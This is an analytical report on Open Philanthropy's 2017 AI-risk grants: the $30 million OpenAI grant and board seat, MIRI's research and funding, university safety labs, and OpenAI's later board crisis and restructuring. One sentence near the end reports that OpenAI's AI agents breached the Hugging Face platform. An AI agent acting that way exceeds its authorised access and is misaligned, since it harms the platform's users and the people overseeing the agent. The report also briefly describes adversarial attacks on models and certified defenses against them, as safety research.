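# Open Philanthropy's Review of 2017 and Its Grants on AI Risk

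## What the review reported about AI

Open Philanthropy is a San Francisco funder that advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on giving away their fortune. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. It funds a small number of causes, and since 2016 one of its priorities has been the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe through accident or misuse. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, published on 20 March 2018, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, reported about $40 million in 2017 grants to address that risk. Three quarters of the money went to OpenAI, an AI laboratory.

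### The funder and its donors

Karnofsky had earlier co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator originally meant for someone with, say, $5,000 to give and a few hours to think about it. Tuna and Moskovitz, by contrast, might give away billions of dollars within their lifetimes. They could spend decades studying the issues, hire their own staff and create new organizations. Karnofsky gave this account at an event in San Francisco on 4 December 2017, and GiveWell (2018) published the transcript.

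Open Philanthropy developed inside GiveWell, where it was first called GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky had hoped it would be a separate organization by the end of 2016, but the separation took longer. *The Open Philanthropy Project is now an independent organization* (Karnofsky, 2017), the announcement of 12 June 2017, described a limited liability company that would operate largely like a nonprofit and keep sharing an office and some staff with GiveWell.

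Open Philanthropy recommends most of its grants to another organization, which has the final legal say. Its post on its grantmaking process explained that since mid-2015 most of the money has come from a donor-advised fund, an account at that organization. Staff investigate and recommend each grant, and at the time both Tuna and Karnofsky had to sign off. The yearly totals count these recommended grants. In a footnote to *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky adds that a recommendation was generally conditional on a grant agreement and final checks, so payment could follow months later. This lag makes it harder to reconstruct the 2017 total from individual grants.

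### Hits-based giving and the 50/40/10 rule

Karnofsky calls the funder's approach hits-based giving. The funder tries many risky projects, expects a lot of them to fail badly, and hopes a few successes are big enough to justify the whole portfolio. In the San Francisco talk, he compared this to venture capital. His example from philanthropy was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on improved crops, which many people credit with the green revolution and with saving more than a billion people from starvation. He said that if a funder tried ten projects like that and only one worked, it could still have a good return.

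A good hits-based portfolio and a bad one look much alike in their early years because neither has produced much. Karnofsky had already called AI "a very long-time-horizon cause" in the review of 2016, so a lack of results by early 2018 would have been weak evidence about whether the AI grants were good.

Bold grants are also hard to get past a committee, so Open Philanthropy requires few people to agree to a grant. It picks a cause, hires a program officer who knows it well, and mostly defers to that person. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) described the ideal as people who decide as he and Tuna would with more expertise, context and time.

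The 50/40/10 rule sets numerical limits on this deference. Under the version Open Philanthropy added to its process post in March 2017, at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking must go to grants whose case Karnofsky and Tuna understand and accept. Up to 40% may go to grants that don't persuade them, provided they can easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% is discretionary and goes through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks for anything that might endanger the funder. Karnofsky's example of the middle category is a grassroots group in Florida. He can see that organizing people is useful in general, but he does not know the people or the politics there, so he approves the grant and counts it toward the 40%.

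AI fit this scheme less well than criminal justice or farm animal welfare, where an outside specialist ran the program. Daniel Dewey worked on AI full-time, and Nick Beckstead, Helen Toner and Karnofsky spent part of their time on it. Karnofsky was also one of the two people who approved the AI grants. If the rule applied to the AI portfolio as a whole in 2017, the OpenAI grant must have been in the first category, grants that Karnofsky and Tuna believed in themselves. It made up 75% of the money, which was more than the other two categories combined could include.

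### How the review treats AI

The review is dated 20 March 2018 in Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, a year and six days after its predecessor. Karnofsky goes through the previous year's plans in order, quoting each passage under the words "Last year, we wrote" and giving the result beneath it. This unusual and rather admirable format lets readers easily check each plan against its outcome.

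However, the method can only test predictions made in the earlier plan, and the only prediction for AI was about money. Karnofsky had written that work on AI and three other causes would continue "much as we did in 2016", and had guessed their combined total. He had set no targets for research produced, researchers trained or policies changed, so in March 2018 there were none to compare with the results.

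The review's main coverage of AI is a single bullet point of figures. About $40 million went to work on potential risks of advanced AI, including $30 million to OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious accidents, through grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley AI Research, and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford. Karnofsky also briefly mentions that staff had completed an internal look back at the AI grants, and he names AI in lists of causes. He does not explain why OpenAI received so much or mention that he had joined its board as part of the arrangement. He also does not mention the AI fellowship, although he had told the San Francisco audience fifteen weeks earlier that the deadline had just passed for a program to help junior researchers enter AI safety.

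The review's section on impact leaves out AI but covers other causes. Karnofsky credits a criminal justice grantee with a significant role in two Illinois laws, and cites cage-free pledges from all of the top 25 US grocers. He says that such hints of impact come mainly from the causes where the giving is most mature and near-term, which is a fair reason for leaving AI out. But the review of 2016 had given AI its own section, which stated a strategy and admitted that the funder could not yet point to tangible impact. The review of 2017 did neither, although spending on AI was almost four times as large as the year before.

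### Where the $40 million went

Open Philanthropy's grant pages give most of the details of the three technical grants. The largest went to MIRI, a nonprofit research group, which got $3.75 million over three years to spend on any of its work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Liang's lab got $1,337,600 over four years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $1.45 million for Berkeley AI Research. The three grants total about $6.54 million, which matches the review.

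That leaves about $3.5 million that Karnofsky did not itemize. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records the largest piece, a $1,536,222 grant for work on AI governance. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $404,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Future of Life Institute received a further $100,000, mainly to run a call for proposals in technical AI research, according to *Future of Life Institute — General Support* from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The funder now files that last grant under a category other than AI, so it may not belong in the sum. Even with it, the three grants total only $2.04 million.

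Two other grants have 2017 dates but don't explain the gap, because Karnofsky had already counted both in the roughly $11 million of AI grants for 2016. He was counting recommendations, and the award dates came later. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists $1,995,425 for Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford, with an award date of March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates a $2.4 million grant to Yoshua Bengio's machine learning institute to July 2017, while Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* dates it to May.

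| Grantee | Amount | Award date | Place in the annual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30,000,000 | March 2017 | 2017, named |
| MIRI | $3,750,000 | October 2017 | 2017, named |
| Berkeley AI Research | about $1,450,000 | October 2017 | 2017, named |
| Percy Liang's lab, Stanford | $1,337,600 | May 2017 | 2017, named |
| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | May 2017 | 2017, probably in the unnamed remainder |
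| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | about $404,000 | July 2017 | 2017, probably in the unnamed remainder |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | May 2017 | 2017, possibly under another cause |
| Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | March 2017 | 2016, named |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | July 2017 (May in Good Ventures' record) | 2016, named |

The list adds up to $38.6 million without the two grants from the 2016 count and $43.0 million with them. Karnofsky's totals for the four causes ($20 million, $20 million, $40 million and $15 million) are all multiples of $5 million. To the nearest $5 million, $38.6 million rounds to $40 million and $43.0 million rounds to $45 million. Rounding therefore most likely explains the missing $1.5 million or so, perhaps along with a few small grants. The "remaining $3.5 million" comes partly from subtracting exact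 sums from a round total.

The amounts Karnofsky lists for 2017 add up to a little over $140 million, excluding about $90 million for GiveWell's charities. The OpenAI grant was roughly a fifth of that $140 million.

### The forecast and the OpenAI grant

In the post of 14 March 2017, Karnofsky had guessed that AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare would together account for $70–90 million in 2017. The total was about $95 million, slightly above his range. Without OpenAI, it was about $65 million, which is below the range.

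| Cause | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | $11 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $21 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $15 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $67 million | $95 million | $65 million |

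(All figures are approximate.) Apart from OpenAI, AI spending did not grow in 2017. It was about what it had been the year before.

The post does not mention OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the forecast already included the $30 million. The grant became public the same month. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its explanation in March, Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* gives a March award date, and Vipul Naik, who tracks such donations, was discussing it on Facebook by the 31st, according to the list of posts in his *Open Philanthropy Project*. Karnofsky, who was about to join OpenAI's board, almost certainly knew on 14 March that the grant was likely, because a grant of this size takes more than two weeks to arrange. OpenAI had approached the funder, the funder had responded with its own proposal, and visits and talks with other laboratories had followed.

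Karnofsky's wording nevertheless fits a forecast that left out the $30 million grant to OpenAI. He expected the amounts to be "broadly similar" to those of 2016 and said it was hard to tell whether a given cause would go up or down. Had he counted the grant, AI would clearly have gone up, since the grant alone was nearly three times the cause's 2016 total. The other grants in the four causes would have had to total $40–60 million, down from $67 million the year before, and he mentions no such cut. He probably left the grant out, either because he wrote the passage before it was approved or because he did not want to give away an announcement. If so, the grants he had forecast fell a little short of his range, and only the exceptional OpenAI grant took the total above it. In 2018 he gave the $95 million total alongside the old range without comment.

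The total for the four causes is also higher because the review counts the whole OpenAI grant in 2017, although Open Philanthropy promised the money as $10 million a year for three years. Counting only that grant's first year would have put the total at $75 million, inside the range, but a consistent count would also have to spread out the other multi-year grants.

### Plans for 2018

The plans do not include a separate budget for AI. Karnofsky expected grants to continue in AI and five other areas, totaling well over $100 million, and did not expect to seek much higher giving for several years. At the San Francisco event, he had said that each main cause got tens of millions of dollars a year and that he did not want to be much more precise.

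Hiring was a major priority. Karnofsky most wanted generalist research analysts, as a long-term investment in people who might become core contributors. Open Philanthropy was also still short of operations staff. None of the jobs he describes is specific to AI, but the AI work relied mostly on senior generalists who gave it part of their time, so it stood to gain from more generalists.

In the plan most relevant to AI, Karnofsky expected to work on whether to expand the budgets of near-termist causes, which help people and animals alive now, or to hold funds back for later long-termist work, which aims to protect future generations. Long-termist work includes AI, which he had named in the December talk as one of the two biggest global catastrophic risks, along with pandemics. He tentatively expected to recommend large allocations to long-termist work but found it "generally less shovel-ready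 today", meaning that fewer organizations were ready to use the money well. He had told the San Francisco audience that Open Philanthropy sometimes decided a particular piece of AI work really needed doing, wrote up the case for it, and then looked for someone to do it.

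## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's largest grant of 2017 went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, and wanted a close partnership in return.

### Terms and reasoning

Open Philanthropy published the terms in March 2017. It would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (safety research on the goals AI systems pursue), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

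Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within 20 years. It thought its work on AI would matter most if that happened. In that case, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Such laboratories also employed many of the best researchers, so they could make safety research respectable and offer careers in it.

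Very few laboratories fit the description, and fewer could take a grant. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI, which could take one, and Google's DeepMind, with a company called Vicarious as a possible third. Karnofsky told an audience that June that the funder knew how to influence universities but had "no idea how to make a difference with industry", since it could not make a grant to Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups.

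Open Philanthropy cared more about working with OpenAI than about the money's direct effect, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it learn about the field, meet leading researchers and react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. On this reasoning, it made more sense to compare the grant with other ways to gain influence at a leading laboratory, of which there were hardly any, than with the safety research that $30 million would buy elsewhere.

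Open Philanthropy's argument is weakest on what one director could change. It listed subjects Karnofsky would speak up for but named no decision he hoped to alter. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, based on tax filings and archived web pages, lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017. The others included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all co-founders of OpenAI.

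Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had also disagreed about openness. At its launch, OpenAI stressed distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce risk or increase it, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse and accidents. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still thought they might disagree again, and it counted their different starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership because those differences would lead to productive discussion.

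### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed near the bottom of its explanation that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure was candid, but it leaves out how the ties bore on the decision. Open Philanthropy's judgment that OpenAI was one of the two best-placed laboratories rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky also had to approve the grant, which put him on the board of his housemates' employer.

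Karnofsky said in June that he and his colleagues had discussed the grant's pros and cons at length with the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and others who worried most about AI risk. He did not say what they had advised. Both organizations also received money from Open Philanthropy.

### The criticisms of 2017

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. If the money meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing. He worried that newcomers to the subject a year later would see OpenAI among the safety grants of the field's main funder and take that as an endorsement. If the other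 safety groups it funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, newcomers would take it as a consensus.

One commenter on the post objected, asking for any evidence that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement when it already had money, famous founders and its pick of recruits. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might matter a good deal in the short term. Hoffman replied that if the grant materially scaled up OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that he thought would increase the danger from AI. If it didn't, he argued, OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement.

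The worry about speeding up AI came up again at a San Francisco event on 6 June 2017 (transcript in GiveWell, 2017). An audience member said that OpenAI seemed to be working toward general AI, while Google focused on narrow applications, and asked whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome.

Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and did not claim to be free of concerns about it. He said Open Philanthropy aimed less to empower OpenAI as it was than to become part of it and help shape it. He also found the common picture of a race between safety research and capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) "pretty misleading", because he expected safety research to become more tractable as powerful AI came closer. He thought much of the value of early safety research came from building a community of people used to thinking about the problem. He doubted that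 ten years of pure safety research before any progress in capabilities would be worth much.

He had a point, since it is hard to study the failures of systems nobody has built, but this does not resolve the worry about speed. If the best safety research has to wait for powerful systems, the period when those systems exist but are not yet dangerous is especially valuable, and faster progress may shorten it. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. He did not accept that OpenAI was therefore a negative force, and said the grant had largely been about taking part in its early decisions.

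### The for-profit arm and the end of the seat

OpenAI's plans soon outgrew a grant of this size. In a timeline published during a legal fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer, its leaders and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit. Talks with Musk broke down in September over his demand for control. Within about six months of Open Philanthropy's grant to a nonprofit, OpenAI's leaders were therefore negotiating over how to set up a company, a possibility Open Philanthropy had not mentioned in March.

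OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, while Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board. Courthouse News reported that Altman emailed Musk that month to assure him investors understood "they should never expect a profit".

Around the turn of 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded a rival, Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, sat on OpenAI's board until the fall of 2021, when he left, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his wife's role at Anthropic. He had stayed on for months while she helped build the company, and the three-year grant had run out more than a year before he left.

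Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board on 8 September 2021. She had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her for a seat that seemed permanent. A commenter under his essay disagrees, saying that the arrangement covered only three years, so Karnofsky may have nominated Toner but could not have forced her appointment. The commenter's version fits the terms of the grant better. Open Philanthropy probably had no formal power over OpenAI by the time the board broke up.

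### The board crisis and the restructuring

On 17 November 2023 directors Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley fired Altman as chief executive. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Within five days most of the staff had threatened to quit and Altman was back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

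Both women testified when the lawsuit came to trial in 2026. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candor. She also said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

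This testimony counts against the theory behind the grant. Open Philanthropy had sought influence through a seat on the board, but the board lacked both information and the power to enforce its most important decision. Toner and McCauley were describing the later years, when OpenAI had investors and a valuable product. Karnofsky may have had more say in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. But Open Philanthropy had wanted influence for the period when AI became powerful, and by then a board seat carried much less of it.

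*Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blog post about his testimony, relates that in the days after the firing the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, with both Amodeis on the call. A merger would have put OpenAI under the control of a company run by Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law. Sutskever said he had been very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the director most in favor. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. This account relies on one participant's memory.

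The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. OpenAI had already reorganized in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a large stake in the corporation. By December 2026 the foundation held $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

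In 2023 Karnofsky gave up running Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk directly. Moskovitz was "frankly somewhat relieved", because he thought people with Karnofsky's knowledge were in very short supply. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

### What OpenAI would have done without the money

Moskovitz, the donor, gave the fullest defense of the grant's effect on OpenAI in a forum comment, after rereading messages from around 2016 and debriefing Karnofsky.

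Moskovitz put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is easy to accept because OpenAI had launched in December 2015. It is harder to tell whether the grant made OpenAI grow faster. He thought that without the money, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Alternatively, its original backers might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

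In his telling, Altman had not needed to sell a board seat, and the attitude was closer to a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". An exhibit from the Musk trial is consistent with this account. The Verge reported that, before OpenAI existed, Altman had suggested Moskovitz to Musk as one of five people to govern the new laboratory.

Moskovitz was replying to a critic who argued that AI research is unpredictable, so each extra experiment a laboratory can afford raises its chance of a result that attracts the next big investor. On this view, even a modest grant could have helped OpenAI reach the point where Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019. Moskovitz answered that OpenAI would only have had to replace $30 million, at any valuation, and could have done so with a much less impressive result. He added that OpenAI should have been able to draw on the pledges of up to $1 billion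 from its first funders, including Musk.

Altman's testimony in 2026 weakens this last point. Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, which left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. Moskovitz's Good Ventures was among the major donors. If Good Ventures paid one $10 million installment that year, it supplied about a fifth of the total.

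That largely settles Hoffman's dilemma. The grant was much more than a nominal 3%, and the commenter who distinguished pledges from cash was right. But Open Philanthropy also can't treat its money as a mere entry fee, because the grant helped keep OpenAI going when it was short of cash.

The grant probably had a modest effect on the pace of AI, and it could have either sped it up or slowed it down. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of fundraising, $30 million was worth about seven months. OpenAI's leaders had accepted by mid-2017 that they needed billions, so a cash shortage would probably have sent them to investors earlier, as Moskovitz supposed. OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that Brockman and Sutskever were open to staying with the nonprofit if it could raise enough, but $30 million was far too little. Turning to investors earlier might have brought in larger sums sooner and sped up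 the work. It might equally have gone badly, because OpenAI would have had less to show them. The grant may have slowed AI progress, as Moskovitz hoped, but he was judging his own grant and gave little evidence for this.

### The three questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the three-year term, when it would consider a renewal. It planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how well the two organizations agreed about the risks.

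OpenAI is still a leading group. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* put its value at $852 billion in May 2026. Open Philanthropy predicted in 2017 that OpenAI would be "extraordinarily important" if transformative AI came early, and this part of its reasoning has held up best. Its advisers had a conflict of interest, but they were right about OpenAI's prospects.

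There is much less evidence that the partnership changed OpenAI. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but he named no decision that came out differently as a result. He also warned that legal limits might restrict what anyone could share, and that it is hard to prove what any single director has changed. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders still have little more to rely on than the word of the people who made the grant. OpenAI's safety research is not strong evidence either. By June 2017 its researchers had published a method for training AI from human feedback, which they used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were the main authors, and the work came too soon after the grant to credit much of it to the partnership.

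The effect on the funder's own thinking is just as hard to trace. Moskovitz later wrote that over about five years he had come to expect advanced AI sooner, but he did not attribute the change to working with OpenAI. The funder now pays for outside scrutiny of OpenAI. One of its grantees, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, more than OpenAI received, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

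The people who connected the two organizations mostly ended up at odds with OpenAI's leadership about the risks. The Amodeis left to compete with OpenAI, Karnofsky followed them, and Toner voted to fire its chief executive. Christiano instead joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026 to work on safety oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He was encouraged that other directors and OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously, and he hoped to reduce the risk from the inside, much as Open Philanthropy had hoped to do with its grant nine years earlier.

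## Grants to MIRI, university labs and doctoral students

With the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy tried to reach researchers in industry. For academia it relied on field building, which means funding people and institutions so that a lasting community of researchers forms around a neglected problem. According to GiveWell's transcript, Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience in June 2017 that AI safety had a chicken-and-egg problem. Senior researchers already had their own interests and were hard to win over to a topic they had spent little time on. Junior researchers would hesitate to enter a field without senior people in it, because they would doubt it offered a career.

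Open Philanthropy therefore planned to fund whatever senior researchers it could and to start a fellowship for junior ones. Karnofsky didn't expect either effort to work very well without the other. He accepted that if the field did grow, it would be very hard to say which grants had caused the growth. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had run into the same difficulty in a report on earlier philanthropists who built fields. They had usually funded everything that might work, and afterwards nobody could tell what had worked.

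Karnofsky thought there was plenty of precedent for successful field building and that Open Philanthropy might as well try. But he was drawing on success stories, and he conceded later in the talk that it is too hard to find all the philanthropic bets that failed. So although field building can clearly work, nobody knows how often it does.

### MIRI and the $500,000 grant of 2016

MIRI worked outside academia and industry. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mainly publicized the problems of AI safety. In 2013 it changed its name and switched to technical research, on an agenda it called Agent Foundations. Most AI researchers build systems and study how they behave, but MIRI's staff tried to develop a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. They hoped this theory would help people build advanced AI they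 could rely on.

Much of this work was about logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory treats a reasoner as if it already knew every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a mathematician can know all the axioms of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a conjecture is true. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities to such conjectures before anyone had proved or refuted them.

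Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate and set up an extensive review. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) and eight outside academics examined recent work that MIRI considered noteworthy, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

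The advisers also agreed strongly that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks that was already driving the field. Yet Open Philanthropy stressed the possibility of early arrival when it explained its OpenAI grant the following March. Funding MIRI made most sense as a hedge in case AI took longer or developed in some other way.

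MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research, but a funder also had no practical way to tell good work of this kind from bad.

Open Philanthropy turned down a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 instead. It still supported a grant because it thought its assessment might be wrong and wanted to support researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also gave MIRI credit for writing in depth about how to give AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers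 more dismissive of the problem. It thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount it felt would best signal its attitude.

### Logical induction and the larger grants

In 2016, no outside academic reviewed the result that MIRI considered its most impressive, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI released it that autumn as *Logical Induction*. In a fundraising post, MIRI described the result as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to conjectures that "outpaces deduction", meaning that it produces good estimates before proofs are found.

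The method works like a betting market. Every mathematical statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and simple computer programs trade at those prices. The algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that such a program could detect, the program could profit from it forever, so over time the prices must reflect it. For example, if the digits of pi look random to any fast program, the price of the claim that some remote digit is a 7 will settle at about 10% long before anyone could calculate the digit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it is important in theory because it proves that one method can satisfy many reasonable demands on such probabilities at once.

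Open Philanthropy recommended the $3.75 million grant in October 2017 and gave two main reasons in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research. Second, it had made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

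Open Philanthropy's advisers had not changed their minds, and on balance their opinions and arguments still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it now saw a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for a hits-based funder. One glowing review after so many lukewarm ones supported an increase from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. That review is modest evidence, because a funder that consults a dozen experts about a difficult idea and then keeps looking will probably find an enthusiast eventually, even if the idea is mediocre.

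Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI kept growing. In February 2019 it recommended further support, which an addition that November brought to $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. With the remaining 2019 money, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. About $1.46 million was originally to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders covered that share.

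In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. When it announced further grants in 2019 and 2020, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it mentioned no new review of the research. A committee on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, set the amounts of both grants by combining its members' judgments. The 2017 review of logical induction may have counted as the stronger case, but it is hard to see how it justified more than tripling the annual support by 2020.

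MIRI had meanwhile changed its approach. It wrote in its *2017 in Review* (2018) that it had delayed the review until late 2018 so that it could refer to an update explaining its "new work". In that update, MIRI said it would keep most of its new results private by default, which must have made its research harder for outsiders to judge. In December 2020, ten months after the largest grant, its director Nate Soares announced that the private research begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI later made public communication and policy its priority, and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

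The 2020 grant was probably Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's total contributions as $14,758,050, and the four general support grants plus a $150,000 grant for retraining people in AI safety add up to within $2,000 of that total.

### The Berkeley and Stanford labs

The university grants were smaller and much easier to defend. Open Philanthropy gave $1,450,016 for a four-year project at Berkeley by the professors Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Each would spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start with objective misspecification, in which a robot's formal goal leaves out something its designers wanted, so the robot misbehaves while doing exactly what they told it to do.

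Open Philanthropy first gave Percy Liang at Stanford $25,000 to plan the project. The main grant of $1,337,600 supported Liang and about three graduate students from July 2017 to July 2021. Liang was interested in protecting AI systems from deliberate attacks, checking that they were implemented correctly, making them detect when their outputs are uncertain, and giving them goals in ordinary language.

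Both grants aimed to make progress on technical problems, train younger researchers and help establish AI safety as an academic field. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but it left the agenda open and expected to discuss the differences over time. Liang had already changed Dewey's mind once about a line of research that Dewey had doubted. Open Philanthropy planned detailed check-ins every six months, and thought that if it did not renew, the most likely reason would be that Liang found alignment research a poor fit for himself or his students.

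Some of the Stanford work concerned adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Earlier defenses had often failed once somebody invented a better attack. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who listed Open Philanthropy among their funders, trained a small network to read handwritten digits and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could push the error rate above 35%. The guarantee is weak and the task is easy, but the proof also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet.

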